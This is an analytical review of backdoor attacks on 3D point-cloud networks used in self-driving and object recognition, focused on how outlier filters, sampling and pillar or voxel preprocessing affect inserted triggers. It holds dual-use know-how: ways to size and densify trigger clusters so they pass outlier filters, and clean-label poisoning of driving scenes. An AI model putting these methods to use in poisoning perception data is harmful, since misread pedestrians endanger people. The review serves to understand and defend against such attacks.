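# How voxelization, downsampling and outlier filtering affect backdoor triggers in 3D point clouds

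## Point clouds, backdoor triggers and the steps before the network

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that trace the surfaces of an object or a scene. Self-driving cars and robots produce point clouds with laser sensors, and neural networks use them to distinguish pedestrians from cars. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor in the network. The network then works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Software usually alters the cloud before it reaches the network by filtering out stray points, thinning the rest or sorting them into the cells of a grid, and any of these steps can alter the trigger or remove some of it. Preprocessing here means every step before the network's learned layers, including the random changes that engineers make to training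 data.

Each point has three coordinates and may carry other values, such as colour, the direction the surface faces (its normal) or the strength of the reflected laser pulse (its intensity). The points have no order. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) noted in *PointNet* that a network's output for a cloud of N points must therefore be the same for all N! orderings. Their network was an early one that reads raw points, and it has been widely copied.

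Driving data comes mostly from LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser. KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes, is the usual test bed. Geiger, Lenz and Stiller report that the scanner on KITTI's recording car has 64 beams, turns ten times a second, has a range of 120 metres and captures about 1.3 million points a second. A detector treats one turn as one scene, so a scene holds on the order of 100,000 points, very few of which fall on any one pedestrian.

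Much of the research on backdoors uses single objects instead. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-drawn models of 40 kinds of man-made object, 9,843 of them for training. Researchers sample 1,024 or 2,048 points from each model's surface rather than scanning an object with a sensor. They can also cut real objects out of KITTI scenes, but these have far fewer points. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) kept only KITTI objects with at least 256 points and trimmed each to exactly 256. The number of points in an object affects how much of the cloud a trigger takes up. A cluster of 32 points added to a 2,048-point chair makes up about 1.5% of the resulting cloud, compared with about 11% for a 256-point pedestrian.

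### A pedestrian with a ball

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the threat with a pedestrian who carries a ball. A company trains a classifier on data from many contributors, one of whom is an attacker. The attacker takes scans of pedestrians, adds to each a small cluster of points where a ball might be, labels the scans "car" and submits them. During training, the network learns to associate the cluster with "car", because the cluster is the only consistent difference between the attacker's scans and those of ordinary pedestrians. Once deployed, the system recognises pedestrians correctly unless one carries a ball in the right place, in which case it classifies that pedestrian as a car. A small sphere-shaped cluster of this sort, in or near the object, is called a ball trigger.

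The attacker in this account has no access to the company's network, training procedure or clean data, but does need enough similar data to train a stand-in network and calculate where to place the cluster. For one pair of classes, Xiang and colleagues also tried 50 random positions at the same average distance from the object. All 50 did worse than the calculated position, some much worse.

Three numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, which must stay high or the owner will notice a problem. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. On ModelNet40, Xiang and colleagues mixed 15 altered clouds with 8,843 clean ones, a poisoning rate under 0.2%. PointNet's clean accuracy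 was 88.5% without the attack and averaged between 88.6% and 88.7% with it, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. On the KITTI objects, the attack made PointNet classify "human" as "vehicle" 91% to 99% of the time, depending on how the points in the cluster were arranged. The researchers inserted these points digitally and did not have anyone carry a real ball.

Success rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Xiang and colleagues add the trigger only to objects of the one class they want misread, while *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) adds it to objects of every class except the target and poisons 10% of the training set. Success is harder to define for driving detectors, which draw labelled boxes around many objects at once. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) counts an attack as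 successful if the box around the pedestrian or cyclist disappears and a "car" box appears within three metres of the trigger. By that measure, Parsons and Li reached 73% after altering 16 of 3,260 training scenes. A cluster of random points, deployed the same way, reached 42% and disrupted detection of the original object every time, so part of the damage may come simply from adding 1,000 points to a pedestrian. Their attack was also easier to notice than those on classifiers, because average precision on clean scenes, the detector's counterpart of clean accuracy, fell by 6.1 points.

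*MIRAGE* also differs from the ball example in that it is a clean-label attack, meaning it leaves every label correct. Most attacks alter labels, which is easy and effective, but any reviewer can then find a pedestrian marked "car". *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds* (2021) describes a poisoned example as having two labels, the true one that fits its content and the one that the trigger stands for. In the clean-label setting, only the true one is written down. The attacker therefore adds the trigger to objects that already belong to the target class, such as real cars, and has to make the network rely on the trigger.

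Backdoor attacks are harder when the poisoned objects keep their correct labels. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks with altered and correct labels on classifiers, at poisoning rates of up to 5%. With altered labels, a ball trigger succeeded in at least 97% of cases on every network and dataset tested; with correct labels, the figure ranged from 47% to 83%. To reach even those rates, the researchers rotated each poisoned object by up to 25 degrees, choosing the rotation that made it look least like its own class to a trained network, so that the ball became easier to learn than the object's own features. On one network and dataset, the rotation raised success from 24% to 54%. Parsons and Li argue that the clean-label attacker is nonetheless the realistic one for driving data, since companies review their annotations but cannot control what stands in the street when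 a recording car goes past.

Triggers come in three kinds:

- Added points: the attacker inserts extra points, as with the carried ball or the large ball on a vehicle's roof that Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, cite from earlier work.
- Changed shape: the attacker adds nothing but moves the points that are already there, for instance by rotating the whole object ten degrees or bending it smoothly.
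- Changed point features: the attacker alters the values that accompany the coordinates, such as the intensity and surface normals that *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024) singles out.

*Information Blackhole* (2026) notes that geometric preprocessing or random changes to training data can weaken the early attacks, which used inserted clusters and rotations. It adds that later attacks used subtler properties of the cloud.

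### From sensor to network

The input to an object classifier needs little preparation. The software starts with the points of one object, sampled from a model's surface or cut out of a scene. To remove sensor noise, it may then run an outlier filter, which deletes points unusually far from their neighbours. Next it samples the cloud down to a fixed number of points, commonly 1,024, because the networks expect inputs of one size. Last, it centres and scales the object so that position and size do not affect the classification. *Pedestrian Detection in 3D Point Clouds using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this last step as subtracting the average of all points from each point, then dividing by the distance from the centre to the farthest point.

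Even this last step can interact with a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a 32-point ball to a 2,048-point chair before scaling. The ball hardly moves the average of the points, but if it extends a quarter farther from the centre than anything else, it sets the scale, and the chair shrinks to about 80% of its usual size. This follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment, and it depends on the order of the steps. Xiang and colleagues insert 32 points into a 2,048-point cloud and sample afterwards, so their results include the effect of sampling. Li and colleagues' formula instead replaces up to 5% of the points in a cloud of fixed size. If that cloud already has its final 1,024 points, no later sampling affects the trigger.

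A driving system does more preprocessing. The order below combines two published designs. Autoware's *Point cloud pre-processing design* documents an open-source driving system, and *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector built for KITTI.

1. Crop boxes delete points on the car's own body and mirrors, which are not part of the scene.
2. A correction shifts each point to make up for the car's movement during the scan.
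3. An outlier filter deletes noise, for example from rain or insects.
4. A merging step combines the clouds from all the car's LiDARs into one.
5. A range filter drops points outside the area the detector covers, to save computation.
6. The detector sorts the remaining points into pillars, which are grid cells 16 centimetres square that span the full height of the scene, so that fast image-processing methods can take over. It keeps at most 12,000 pillars and 100 points in each, and discards any surplus at random.
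7. The network turns the pillars into labelled boxes.

Other detectors use voxels, which are box-shaped cells that also divide the space by height. Autoware also sends the merged cloud to a separate branch that removes the ground points.

None of the steps before the network is meant to stop an attacker. Steps 1 to 4 deal with the sensor's flaws and the car's own geometry, and steps 5 and 6 make detection faster. On a desktop graphics card, Lang and colleagues get from stored cloud to finished boxes in 16.2 milliseconds, of which loading, filtering and sorting into pillars take about four. Outlier removal is a partial exception. Gao and colleagues trace the version used in backdoor research to a defence against attacks that add points, and *STONE* (2025) counts it among the most effective defences to apply before training. On a car, however, engineers set such a filter with rain in mind,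 and one who loosens it because it deletes distant cyclists has no reason to think about ball triggers.

The experiments do not cover every step on this list. Parsons and Li add their trigger to stored KITTI scenes, after the point where a car's own filters would have run, so their results cover only the range filter, the cells and the network. A real object on a street would also have to get through the earlier steps.

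### Training, use, or both

The same preprocessing step can have different effects depending on when it runs. Some steps run only in training, to improve accuracy on unfamiliar scenes. MMDetection3D, an open-source toolbox for building detectors, has separate lists of steps for training and testing. Its example training list shifts and rotates individual objects, mirrors scenes at random, rotates them by up to 45 degrees either way and rescales them by up to 5%. A training-only step cannot remove a trigger from the input once the system is in use. It can only stop the network from learning the trigger, and often it does not. When Li and colleagues added random jitter and scaling to training, attack success fell by no more than 5%.

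A training step may even help the attacker. Lang and colleagues add up to 15 cars and eight cyclists from other scenes to each training scene, copying the points inside each object's box. A trigger inside the box would be copied too, so a handful of poisoned cars could appear in many more scenes than the attacker altered. The step would not copy a trigger that floats just outside the box. Again, this is an inference from how the step works.

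Other steps run only once the network is trained. Xiang and colleagues tested an outlier filter this way. Random sampling thinned the trigger both during training and afterward, but the network had trained without the filter, so the filter had to remove enough of the trigger from each new input to keep it from activating the backdoor.

Steps that run during both training and use, such as sampling to 1,024 points or sorting into pillars, are the least obvious case. Gao and colleagues write preprocessing into the training objective, so the network learns only from P(X), the processed version of a cloud X. If the same processing runs in use, the trigger reaches the network in the form it learned. A ball that always loses half its points may then work as well as a complete one, because the network was never trained on a complete one.

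A step can delete the trigger, thin it, blur it or leave it unchanged. An outlier filter that removes every point of a ball deletes it. Random sampling that keeps 16 of 32 points thins it. A step blurs a trigger if it keeps the points but smears the pattern, as random rotations do to a trigger that consists of one particular rotation. A range filter leaves a ball on a nearby car unchanged.

Which of these happens can often be worked out from geometry, but the change in attack success rate cannot, because the amount of trigger that survives does not determine how strong its effect is. PointNet, for example, keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, and Qi and colleagues proved that its output is therefore fixed by a limited set of critical points. Removing only the other points of a ball-shaped trigger may change nothing, while removing its critical points may leave a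 cluster that looks intact but has no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment with the preprocessing step in place.

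## How outlier filters treat an inserted cluster of points

An outlier filter is the most likely of the usual preprocessing steps to delete an added-points trigger outright. Gao and colleagues chose to deform objects instead of adding points, partly because such filters can weaken or erase inserted points. But an outlier filter only compares distances between points, so a ball floating beside a chair may score as well as the chair does if the ball's points lie close together, even though a person could easily see that the ball doesn't belong.

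### What the filters measure

The standard method is statistical outlier removal, which goes back to work by Rusu and colleagues in 2008 on mapping household rooms. Point Cloud Library's *statistical_outlier_removal.h*, part of an open-source toolkit, describes it as two passes over the cloud. In the first pass, the filter computes each point's neighbour distance d, which is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all these distances. In the second pass, it deletes every point for which

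d > μ + α × σ

The engineer chooses k and the multiplier α. If neighbour distances followed a normal distribution, α = 1 would remove 15.9% of the points even from a clean cloud. The filter computes μ and σ from each cloud, so it may keep a ball of points beside one object and remove the same ball beside another.

Typical settings differ a lot. Point Cloud Library's *Removing outliers using a StatisticalOutlierRemoval filter* uses k = 50 and α = 1, while Open3D's *Point cloud outlier removal* uses k = 20 and α = 2. Backdoor researchers took their settings, k = 2 and α = 1.1, from *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018). *DUP-Net* defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters one at a time to fool a network with no backdoor. Against an attack that shifted points off the surface, the filter raised PointNet's accuracy from 0.7% to 81.4%, but lowered its accuracy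 on clean objects from 88.3% to 86.5%.

Compact groups of points were already hard for this defence to handle. When the attack added three small objects to the cloud, the full defence, which applies the filter and then a network that fills in missing points, reached 68.4% accuracy, while deleting 500 points at random reached 92.4%. Zhou and colleagues explain that their filter removes points that stray from the surface, whereas random deletion is equally likely to remove any point.

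Several variants are in use, and the differences matter for backdoors:

- Some versions have a lower limit as well, μ − α × σ, and also delete points that are unusually close to their neighbours. The sources are not consistent about this. Zhou and colleagues describe both limits in their text, but their formula and algorithm apply only the upper one, as does the account of their filter in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020). Xiang and colleagues describe a filter with both.
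- The version in *STONE* has no threshold. It ranks the points by how far they lie from their neighbours and deletes a fixed number of the worst.
- Radius outlier removal counts neighbours instead of averaging distances. As the manual page that Debian carries for Point Cloud Library's command-line tool defines it, a point stays only if it has a minimum number of neighbours within a set radius.

### When a cluster survives

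Suppose an attacker places m points in a small ball, separated from the object by a gap g that is wider than the ball. Each point in the ball has m − 1 companions. If m is greater than k, all k of its nearest neighbours are in the ball. Its neighbour distance then cannot exceed the ball's diameter, and the gap has no effect on it at all. If m is k or less, the point runs out of companions, and the other k − m + 1 neighbours have to be points on the object, each at least g away. Its neighbour distance is then at least

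(k − m + 1) × g / k

A detached cluster therefore tends to pass when it has more than k points and their spacing resembles the object's.

In this example, the object fits inside a sphere of radius 1 and has 1,024 points scattered at random over four square units of surface. The ball has a radius of 0.05, its points lie at random on its surface, and the gap is 0.3. Standard formulas for random points on a flat surface give the object a mean neighbour distance of 0.039 at k = 2 and 0.130 at k = 30, with standard deviations of about 0.015 and 0.014. The results below for the four cases use α = 1.1 and are calculated, not measured. A real object with edges and thin parts would have a wider spread of distances.

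| Points in the ball | k | Average neighbour distance in the ball | Lower and upper limits | Filter with upper limit only | Filter with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.022 and 0.056 | Most points stay | Most points stay |
| 32 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.022 and 0.056 | Ball stays | More than half the points go |
| 10 | 30 | At least 0.21 | 0.115 and 0.146 | Ball goes | Ball goes |
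| 32 | 30 | 0.066 | 0.115 and 0.146 | Ball stays | Ball goes |

With ten points and k = 30, each point in the ball has nine neighbours inside the ball and 21 on the object. Those 21 alone contribute 21 × 0.3 / 30 = 0.21 to its mean neighbour distance, well over the limit. The ball's large distances also increase the mean and standard deviation, but this raises the upper limit only to about 0.155. With 32 points, every point's 30 nearest neighbours are inside the ball, where no two points are more than 0.1 apart. A filter with only an upper limit therefore cannot remove this ball, however far it is from the object, but a filter that also has a lower limit can, because the ball is too dense.

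The filter's behaviour changes gradually around m = k. In this example, a ball of 25 points would still pass the upper limit at k = 30, since only six of each point's neighbours would lie on the object. The gap between the ball and the object also matters, because points in a ball resting against the object have neighbours on it at close to normal spacing, whatever the value of k. Moving the cluster closer seems to weaken the attack only a little. When Xiang and colleagues placed their cluster almost against a chair, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time, though that comparison used no outlier filter and success generally rose with distance.

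As with k, catching a larger cluster with radius outlier removal requires comparing each point with a larger neighbourhood. Within a radius of 0.1, each point of the ten-point ball has nine neighbours, while a point on the object has eight on average. A minimum of ten neighbours would remove the ball, but also about 70% of the object. Within a radius of 0.2, a point on the object has about 32 neighbours, so a minimum of 20 removes the ten-point ball and almost none of the object, though the 32-point ball would still pass.

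### Matching the object's density

An attacker who expects a filter can therefore choose how many points to add and how tightly to pack them. Xiang and colleagues use 32 points in most of their clusters and adjust the packing. They first compute the neighbour distance of every point in the object with k = 4 and take the median, D. The median is a sensible choice because a few stray points or sharp edges hardly affect it.

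They then try a range of radii for the cluster. For each radius r, they generate random points on a sphere of radius r and compute how far each point's neighbour distance is from D. They take the median of these differences, average the medians over the random draws, and keep the radius with the smallest average. Each cloud gets its own radius, so an object with widely spaced points receives a larger sphere than one with tightly spaced points.

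An object with 2,048 points on four square units of surface has 512 points per square unit. At that density, 32 points need 0.0625 square units, the surface area of a sphere of radius 0.07. For comparison, the researchers also built a cluster without matching its density to the object's. They arranged its 32 points regularly on a sphere whose radius they set by hand at 0.04. That sphere has about a third of the area, so its points are about three times as dense.

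A sphere that matches at k = 4 also matches at k = 2 and at k = 20, as long as k is less than the number of points on the sphere, so matching can protect the cluster even if the attacker does not know which k the filter uses. This is because the part of a sphere's surface within a straight-line distance c of any point on it has an area of exactly πc², the same as on a flat surface, for every c up to the diameter. Random points on a sphere of the right radius therefore have, on average, as many neighbours at each distance as points on a flat panel do.

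Random sampling also keeps the cluster's density matched to the object's. It thins both in the same proportion, so their point spacing grows together. Xiang and colleagues argue that a physical ball would need no matching, because a scanner with a steady scanning rate records the ball and the object at similar density.

### Tests with a filter in use

Xiang and colleagues tested these clusters against the filter from *DUP-Net*, which they describe as deleting points more than 1.1 standard deviations from the mean in either direction, at k = 2. The filter ran only on new inputs, after random sampling. They tested 36 attacks, combining four cluster shapes with nine class pairs, seven from ModelNet40 and two from KITTI. The matched shapes were random points on a sphere, random points throughout a ball, and random points on half a sphere, which imitates the side of a ball that faces the scanner.

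The table shows attack success rates for PointNet, in order of how well the unmatched sphere did against the filter.

| Object and attacker's target | Unmatched sphere, no filter | Unmatched sphere, filter | Least successful matched cluster, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa as monitor | 95.0% | 2.0% | 84.0% |
| Night stand as table | 91.9% | 8.1% | 81.4% |
| Vase as curtain | 93.0% | 9.0% | 87.0% |
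| Cone as lamp | 95.0% | 35.0% | 90.0% |
| Chair as toilet | 94.0% | 49.0% | 81.0% |
| Laptop as chair | 95.0% | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Airplane as wardrobe | 94.0% | 63.0% | 88.0% |
| Vehicle as human (KITTI) | 89.1% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Human as vehicle (KITTI) | 96.4% | 97.0% | 92.4% |

All 27 attacks with matched clusters kept a success rate of at least 81%. On average over the seven ModelNet40 pairs, the filter cut the success rate of the unmatched sphere from 94% to 31%, but that of the matched sphere only from 96% to 94% and that of the matched ball from 95% to 93%. The half sphere fell further, from 96% to 87%, probably because it has only about 16 points, of which sampling leaves about eight, and points along its rim have neighbours on one side only, though this explanation was not tested.

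The unmatched sphere fails because it is too dense. It has far more than the three points that a cluster needs at k = 2, so its distance from the object cannot be the reason the filter deletes it. On the example object, sampling would leave about 16 of the sphere's points, typically spaced slightly over half as far apart as the object's. Their neighbour distances would then be close to the lower limit of 0.022, so the filter would delete some and keep others. A sofa or a night stand has broad panels, so the same 1,024 points cover more surface and lie farther apart. This raises the lower limit, and the whole sphere ends up below it. An airplane is thin and its points lie closer together, so the sphere stands out less. The order of the ModelNet40 rows fits this explanation, although Xiang and colleagues did not measure surface areas.

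Results from other networks also suggest that geometry mainly determines whether the attack succeeds. With the filter on, the attack succeeded 49%, 50% and 49% of the time for chairs on three different architectures, 9% on all three for vases, and 2%, 1% and 2% for sofas. Networks that process points differently would probably not agree so closely unless success depended mainly on whether the cluster survived the filter. The matched clusters still succeeded at least 80% of the time on the two architectures other than PointNet.

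If the dense sphere fails only because of the lower limit, a filter without one should let it through. Point Cloud Library's documented threshold and the formula in *DUP-Net* both have only an upper limit, so by this reasoning either would give little protection even from the unmatched sphere. Nobody appears to have compared filters with and without a lower limit, though it would be simple to do.

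The KITTI rows look like an exception, since the filter barely affected the unmatched sphere there. This is probably because laser scans are uneven, with points close together along each scan line and much farther apart between lines, which gives a large standard deviation. If σ is nearly as large as the mean, the lower limit μ − 1.1σ falls to zero or below, and the filter cannot delete any points for being too dense. This is also an inference, but it suggests that results on evenly sampled computer models overstate what a lower limit can do on sensor data.

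Xiang and colleagues also varied the number of inserted points, using matched balls and three of the ModelNet40 pairs. By the m-against-k rule, a cluster needs three points to supply its own neighbours at k = 2. Sampling keeps each point with a probability of about one half, so a five-point cluster is left with fewer than three points in (1 + 5 + 10) / 32 = 50% of cases. Consistent with this, the measured success rate for five points fell by about half when the filter was on. With 15 or more points, the success rates of all three attacks stayed above 80%. A 15-point cluster has less than a 0.4% chance of being left with fewer than three points.

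These experiments don't test larger values of k, which is a real gap because k = 2 is about the easiest setting for a cluster to pass. A 32-point cluster has about 16 points after sampling. At k = 50, each point would have only 15 neighbours in the cluster and need another 35 from the object, so a cluster well clear of the object would probably fail, matched or not. The attacker could respond by adding 128 points instead, which would leave about 64 after sampling. But a matched sphere with four times as many points has twice the radius, 0.14 instead of 0.07 on the example object, and is easier for a person to spot. A large k also has a drawback for the defender. Points on a thin chair leg or a table edge have fewer close neighbours than those in the middle of a panel, so they start to look like outliers too.

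### Spheres that select among several targets

*STONE* tests a filter with larger neighbourhoods on a trigger that can produce more than one wrong answer. Unlike the triggers above, which always produce the same wrong answer, this one produces an answer that depends on where the sphere is. During training, spheres near different corners of the space around the object are paired with different false labels, up to four in total. The attacker can then choose the wrong answer by choosing where to place the sphere. With four target labels and only 1% of the training set altered, the average success rate was between 94% and 99%, depending on the network and dataset.

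A sphere's position can select the target because the network learns that position fairly precisely. In one test on clouds scaled to fit a unit cube, a sphere worked almost every time at its trained position, but only about 5% of the time when it was 0.26 away. Spheres for different targets therefore have to stay well apart, and *STONE* spreads them out by repeatedly choosing the candidate position farthest from those already taken. This pushes them into the corners of the cube, away from most objects' surfaces. An outlier filter with a large k can detect a wide gap between sphere and object, so separating the targets makes the spheres easier to filter out.

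Each sphere has a radius of 0.05 and contains 1% of the cloud's points, which replace points from the object. For the filter test, the researchers used ShapeNetPart, a dataset of everyday objects, and altered 1% of the training set for each target. The filter scored each point by its 15 or 20 nearest neighbours and deleted the eight or ten points with the worst scores. *STONE* treats filtering as preprocessing of the training samples, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of Xiang and colleagues.

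When the filter deleted ten points, a single-sphere trigger succeeded only 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the number of targets and the neighbourhood size. When the filter deleted only eight, the success rate returned to almost exactly 100%. A two-sphere trigger succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in every setting.

The m-against-k rule explains the pattern if the clouds held 1,024 points, as *STONE*'s ModelNet40 clouds did. A sphere would then have about ten points, fewer than k = 15, so the neighbours of each point would include distant points on the object, and the sphere's points would take the top ten places in the ranking. Deleting ten points removes the whole sphere. Deleting eight leaves two, which were apparently enough to trigger the backdoor. Two spheres have about 20 points, all of which may rank as outliers, but the filter stops after ten. So the filter ranked the points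 well and failed because of its fixed quota. A filter that used a threshold instead might have removed both spheres, but *STONE* does not test one.

Raising the quota is risky because the defender does not know how many points the attacker has added, and on a clean cloud every deletion removes part of the object. In the single-sphere tests, deleting ten points lowered clean accuracy by up to about four percentage points.

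### Dense clusters in a driving scene

The trigger that Parsons and Li use against driving detectors is a more extreme case. They start with 250 points in a sphere of radius one metre and copy them until there are 1,000, shifting the copies by a few millimetres, so most points have several very close neighbours. The sphere also sits at the centre of the pedestrian's or cyclist's box, so there is no gap that would help a filter isolate it. By the m-against-k rule, a filter with only an upper limit should leave the trigger untouched at any of the settings above.

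A lower limit might catch such a cluster in an evenly spaced cloud, but the points in a street scene are unevenly spaced. Laser beams spread out as they travel, so points on a pedestrian 40 metres away lie about four times as far apart as points on one ten metres away. If an engineer filters the whole scene at once, this variation increases the standard deviation and can push the lower limit below zero. The upper limit most affects distant objects with few points. Parsons and Li make a similar argument but do not test it. They name outlier removal as the natural defence against their trigger, but expect it to be weak because an attacker can shape the cluster to pass the filter, and because filtering also removes points from the sparse pedestrians and cyclists that the detector has to find.

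## Filtering training data compared with filtering inputs in use

The matched clusters described above survived a filter that ran only on new inputs, after the network had learned the trigger. In two experiments with an outlier filter on the training data, the ball trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 17% and from 99.9% to 0.03%. In a third, filtering the training data left the attack nearly intact. The number of points in the ball, compared with the number of neighbours the filter checks, explains more of the difference between these results than the timing of the filter does.

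### What the filter must remove at each stage

If a filter deletes every point of every ball from the training data, the network cannot learn to associate the ball with the attacker's label. If a pedestrian later carries the ball past the sensor, it should affect the network's output no more than any other unfamiliar object would, even without an input filter.

A training filter has to catch nearly every poisoned example. Xiang and colleagues needed only eight poisoned clouds to reach success rates above 80% for the three pairs of classes they tried. If a filter cleaned half of their usual 15, the remaining seven or eight might still be enough. When the model is in use, each attack succeeds or fails separately, so a filter that removes the trigger ball from half of the attacker's inputs should cut the success rate by about half.

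Thinning the ball during training may not help. *Appendix of “PointBA”* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that a cube or a cylinder worked about as well as a ball, and that a single-point trigger succeeded about 97% of the time on each of three datasets. The network seems to learn to respond to points in a certain place, whatever shape they form. A filter that leaves one or two points of each ball may therefore only replace a large trigger with a small one. When Gao and colleagues applied random sampling during training, which thins the ball without removing it, the trigger still succeeded 100% of the time.

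The effect of filtering inputs in use largely depends on whether the filter removes the trigger's critical points. Xiang and colleagues examined one example cloud for each of their 36 attacks and found inserted points among PointNet's critical points in all 36. If a filter deleted those points, others in the inserted cluster could become critical instead.

### Three tests of the ball trigger

The ball in these tests comes from *PointBA*. Li and colleagues place a ball of radius 0.05 at a fixed position, where it replaces up to 5% of the cloud's points. Random changes to the ball's size and position made little difference when they altered the labels, but with correct labels, random shifts cut the attack's success rate to as little as 20%.

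Gao and colleagues used a smaller ball with about ten points. They poisoned 10% of ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet40, and trained PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that also groups neighbouring points. Their filter, which used k = 30 and deleted the 100 points with the largest neighbour distances, reduced the ball's success rate from 100% to 17.2%. When they combined the filter with random rotations of up to 20 degrees, the rate was between 6% and 30% on all four networks and three datasets they tried.

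*Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* reports an even larger effect on objects from KITTI. With 5% of the training data poisoned, k = 30 and a threshold of two standard deviations, the ball trigger's success rate on PointNet fell from 99.91% to 0.03%.

Li and colleagues had already filtered the training data, with much less effect. Like Gao and colleagues, they used PointNet++ and ModelNet10, but their ball had about 30 points and they started with the settings from *DUP-Net*. They explain that a filter with a small k cannot remove a ball of that size.

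| Test | Filter ran in | Points in the ball | k | Points deleted | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Training | About 30 | 2 | Beyond 1.1 standard deviations | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Training | About 30 | 10 | Same rule | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Training | About 30 | 20 | Same rule | 97.5% | 91.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Training | About 10 | 30 | The 100 worst | 100% | 17.2% |
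| Xiang and colleagues, matched spheres on ModelNet40 | Use | 32, about 16 after sampling | 2 | Beyond 1.1 standard deviations | 96% | 94% |

The papers describe the filter as part of training but don't make clear whether it also processed the test inputs. If it did, some of the low success rates could come from the filter deleting the trigger balls from those inputs, and not only from the network failing to learn the backdoor.

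### Why the results differ

The two tests on PointNet++ and ModelNet10 give the closest comparison. Both filtered the training data, but the attack survived in one and mostly failed in the other, so the timing of the filtering cannot explain the difference. The rule that compares m, the number of points in the trigger, with k predicts both results, since the 30-point ball had more points than k and the ten-point ball had fewer. The rule also fits the matched clusters, which survived at k = 2.

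None of these papers tests the reverse pairings, a ten-point ball at k = 2 or a matched cluster at k = 30.

Two papers varied k while keeping the trigger the same. Li and colleagues found little effect until k reached 20. At that value, some balls may have had too few points, because their formula sets only a maximum number of replaced points. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* raised k from 2 to 65 with a threshold of one standard deviation. At k = 65, the ball's success rate had fallen to 50.5% on DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours. The paper describes this filter as running "during the evaluation", which probably means it filtered inputs in use.

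The other differences between the experiments remain tangled together:

- Number of points: Xiang and colleagues varied it, but only with k = 2 and the filter in use.
- Rule for deleting points: Gao and colleagues delete almost a tenth of every cloud, ten times as many points as the ball contains. A threshold of two standard deviations may delete far fewer.
- Timing: no paper filters the same ball with the same settings once in training and once in use.
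- Placement: the papers do not even agree on where the ball is.

Li and colleagues scale each cloud to fit a cube with coordinates from 0 to 1 and centre the trigger ball at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), in a corner of the cube and clear of most objects. Gao and colleagues give the same coordinates but scale each cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. If the origin is at the centre of the sphere, as is usual, their trigger lies less than 0.09 from the middle of the object. They describe it as near the object, so they may have placed it elsewhere and copied the coordinates from the original paper. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* gives the centre as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in a unit cube, which is the middle if coordinates run from 0 to 1 and a corner if they run from −0.5 to 0.5.

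The ball's position matters because the filter's effect depends on the gap between the ball and the object. On the example object from the previous section, the points in a ten-point ball would rank among the 100 worst at k = 30 only if their 21 neighbours on the object were, on average, about 0.18 away. A ball in the hollow interior of a dresser could be that far from the surface, but one beside the seat of a chair might not. The same filter could then remove the trigger from some classes and miss it in others. A central position might also explain why half the attacks in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* survived k = 65, even though a ball with 5% of 1,024 points has too few points to supply all 65 neighbours.

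### False labels that stay behind

A training filter deletes points but does not correct labels. Once it has removed the ball from a chair labelled "table", the network trains on a chair with the wrong label. Such mislabelled objects seem to lower clean accuracy. When Gao and colleagues filtered the data containing balls, clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 84.4%. When the trigger was a smooth bend in the object, which the filter could not erase, it fell only from 93.2% to 92.9%. The filter deleted 100 points from every cloud in both cases, so the loss of points cannot explain the difference.

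The likely cause is label noise, meaning training examples whose labels are wrong for no reason the network can detect. The researchers did not test this, but the amount of noise would have been large. They relabelled 10% of the training set as "table", and real tables make up 9.8% of ModelNet10 by Li and colleagues' count, so about half of the objects labelled "table" were something else. While the balls were there, the network could learn that an object was a "table" if it looked like one or had a ball beside it. Without them, it could fit the false labels only by memorising individual objects, and it might then misclassify new objects that resembled them.

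A second comparison in the same experiments supports the same conclusion. A ten-degree rotation trigger survived the outlier filter, and clean accuracy was 91.3%. When Gao and colleagues also rotated the training clouds at random, the trigger's success rate fell to 8% and clean accuracy fell to 88.8%. The trigger that bent objects survived both steps, and clean accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%. Accuracy fell most when either step removed the trigger.

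Label noise would also inflate the attack success rate. A network trained on objects mislabeled as tables will call some chairs tables with or without a ball, and the success rate counts these mistakes. If the whole loss of 8.8 percentage points came from other objects being classified as tables, about 10% of those objects would be affected, which would account for more than half of the remaining 17.2% success rate. Ordinary errors probably also explain a rise in the KITTI test. With the filter still on, adding large random rotations and rescaling raised the ball's success rate from 0.4% to 17% and lowered clean accuracy from 86% to 80%, although neither step should help a ball get past the filter.

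Some results conflict with a simple version of this explanation. On ModelNet10, DGCNN lost only 1.3 percentage points of clean accuracy when the filter and small rotations reduced the ball's success rate to 10%, even though its training data had the same false labels. Adding large rotations and rescaling brought PointNet++ back to 90.8% accuracy, perhaps because random changes make individual examples harder to memorise. On KITTI, the network trained on balls lost 0.9 points with the filter, within the range of 0.3 to 2.7 for the other triggers, most of which still worked. The poisoning rate there was half as high, which may have limited the loss. Training a network on the same false labels without inserting a ball would show how much the labels alone reduce accuracy.

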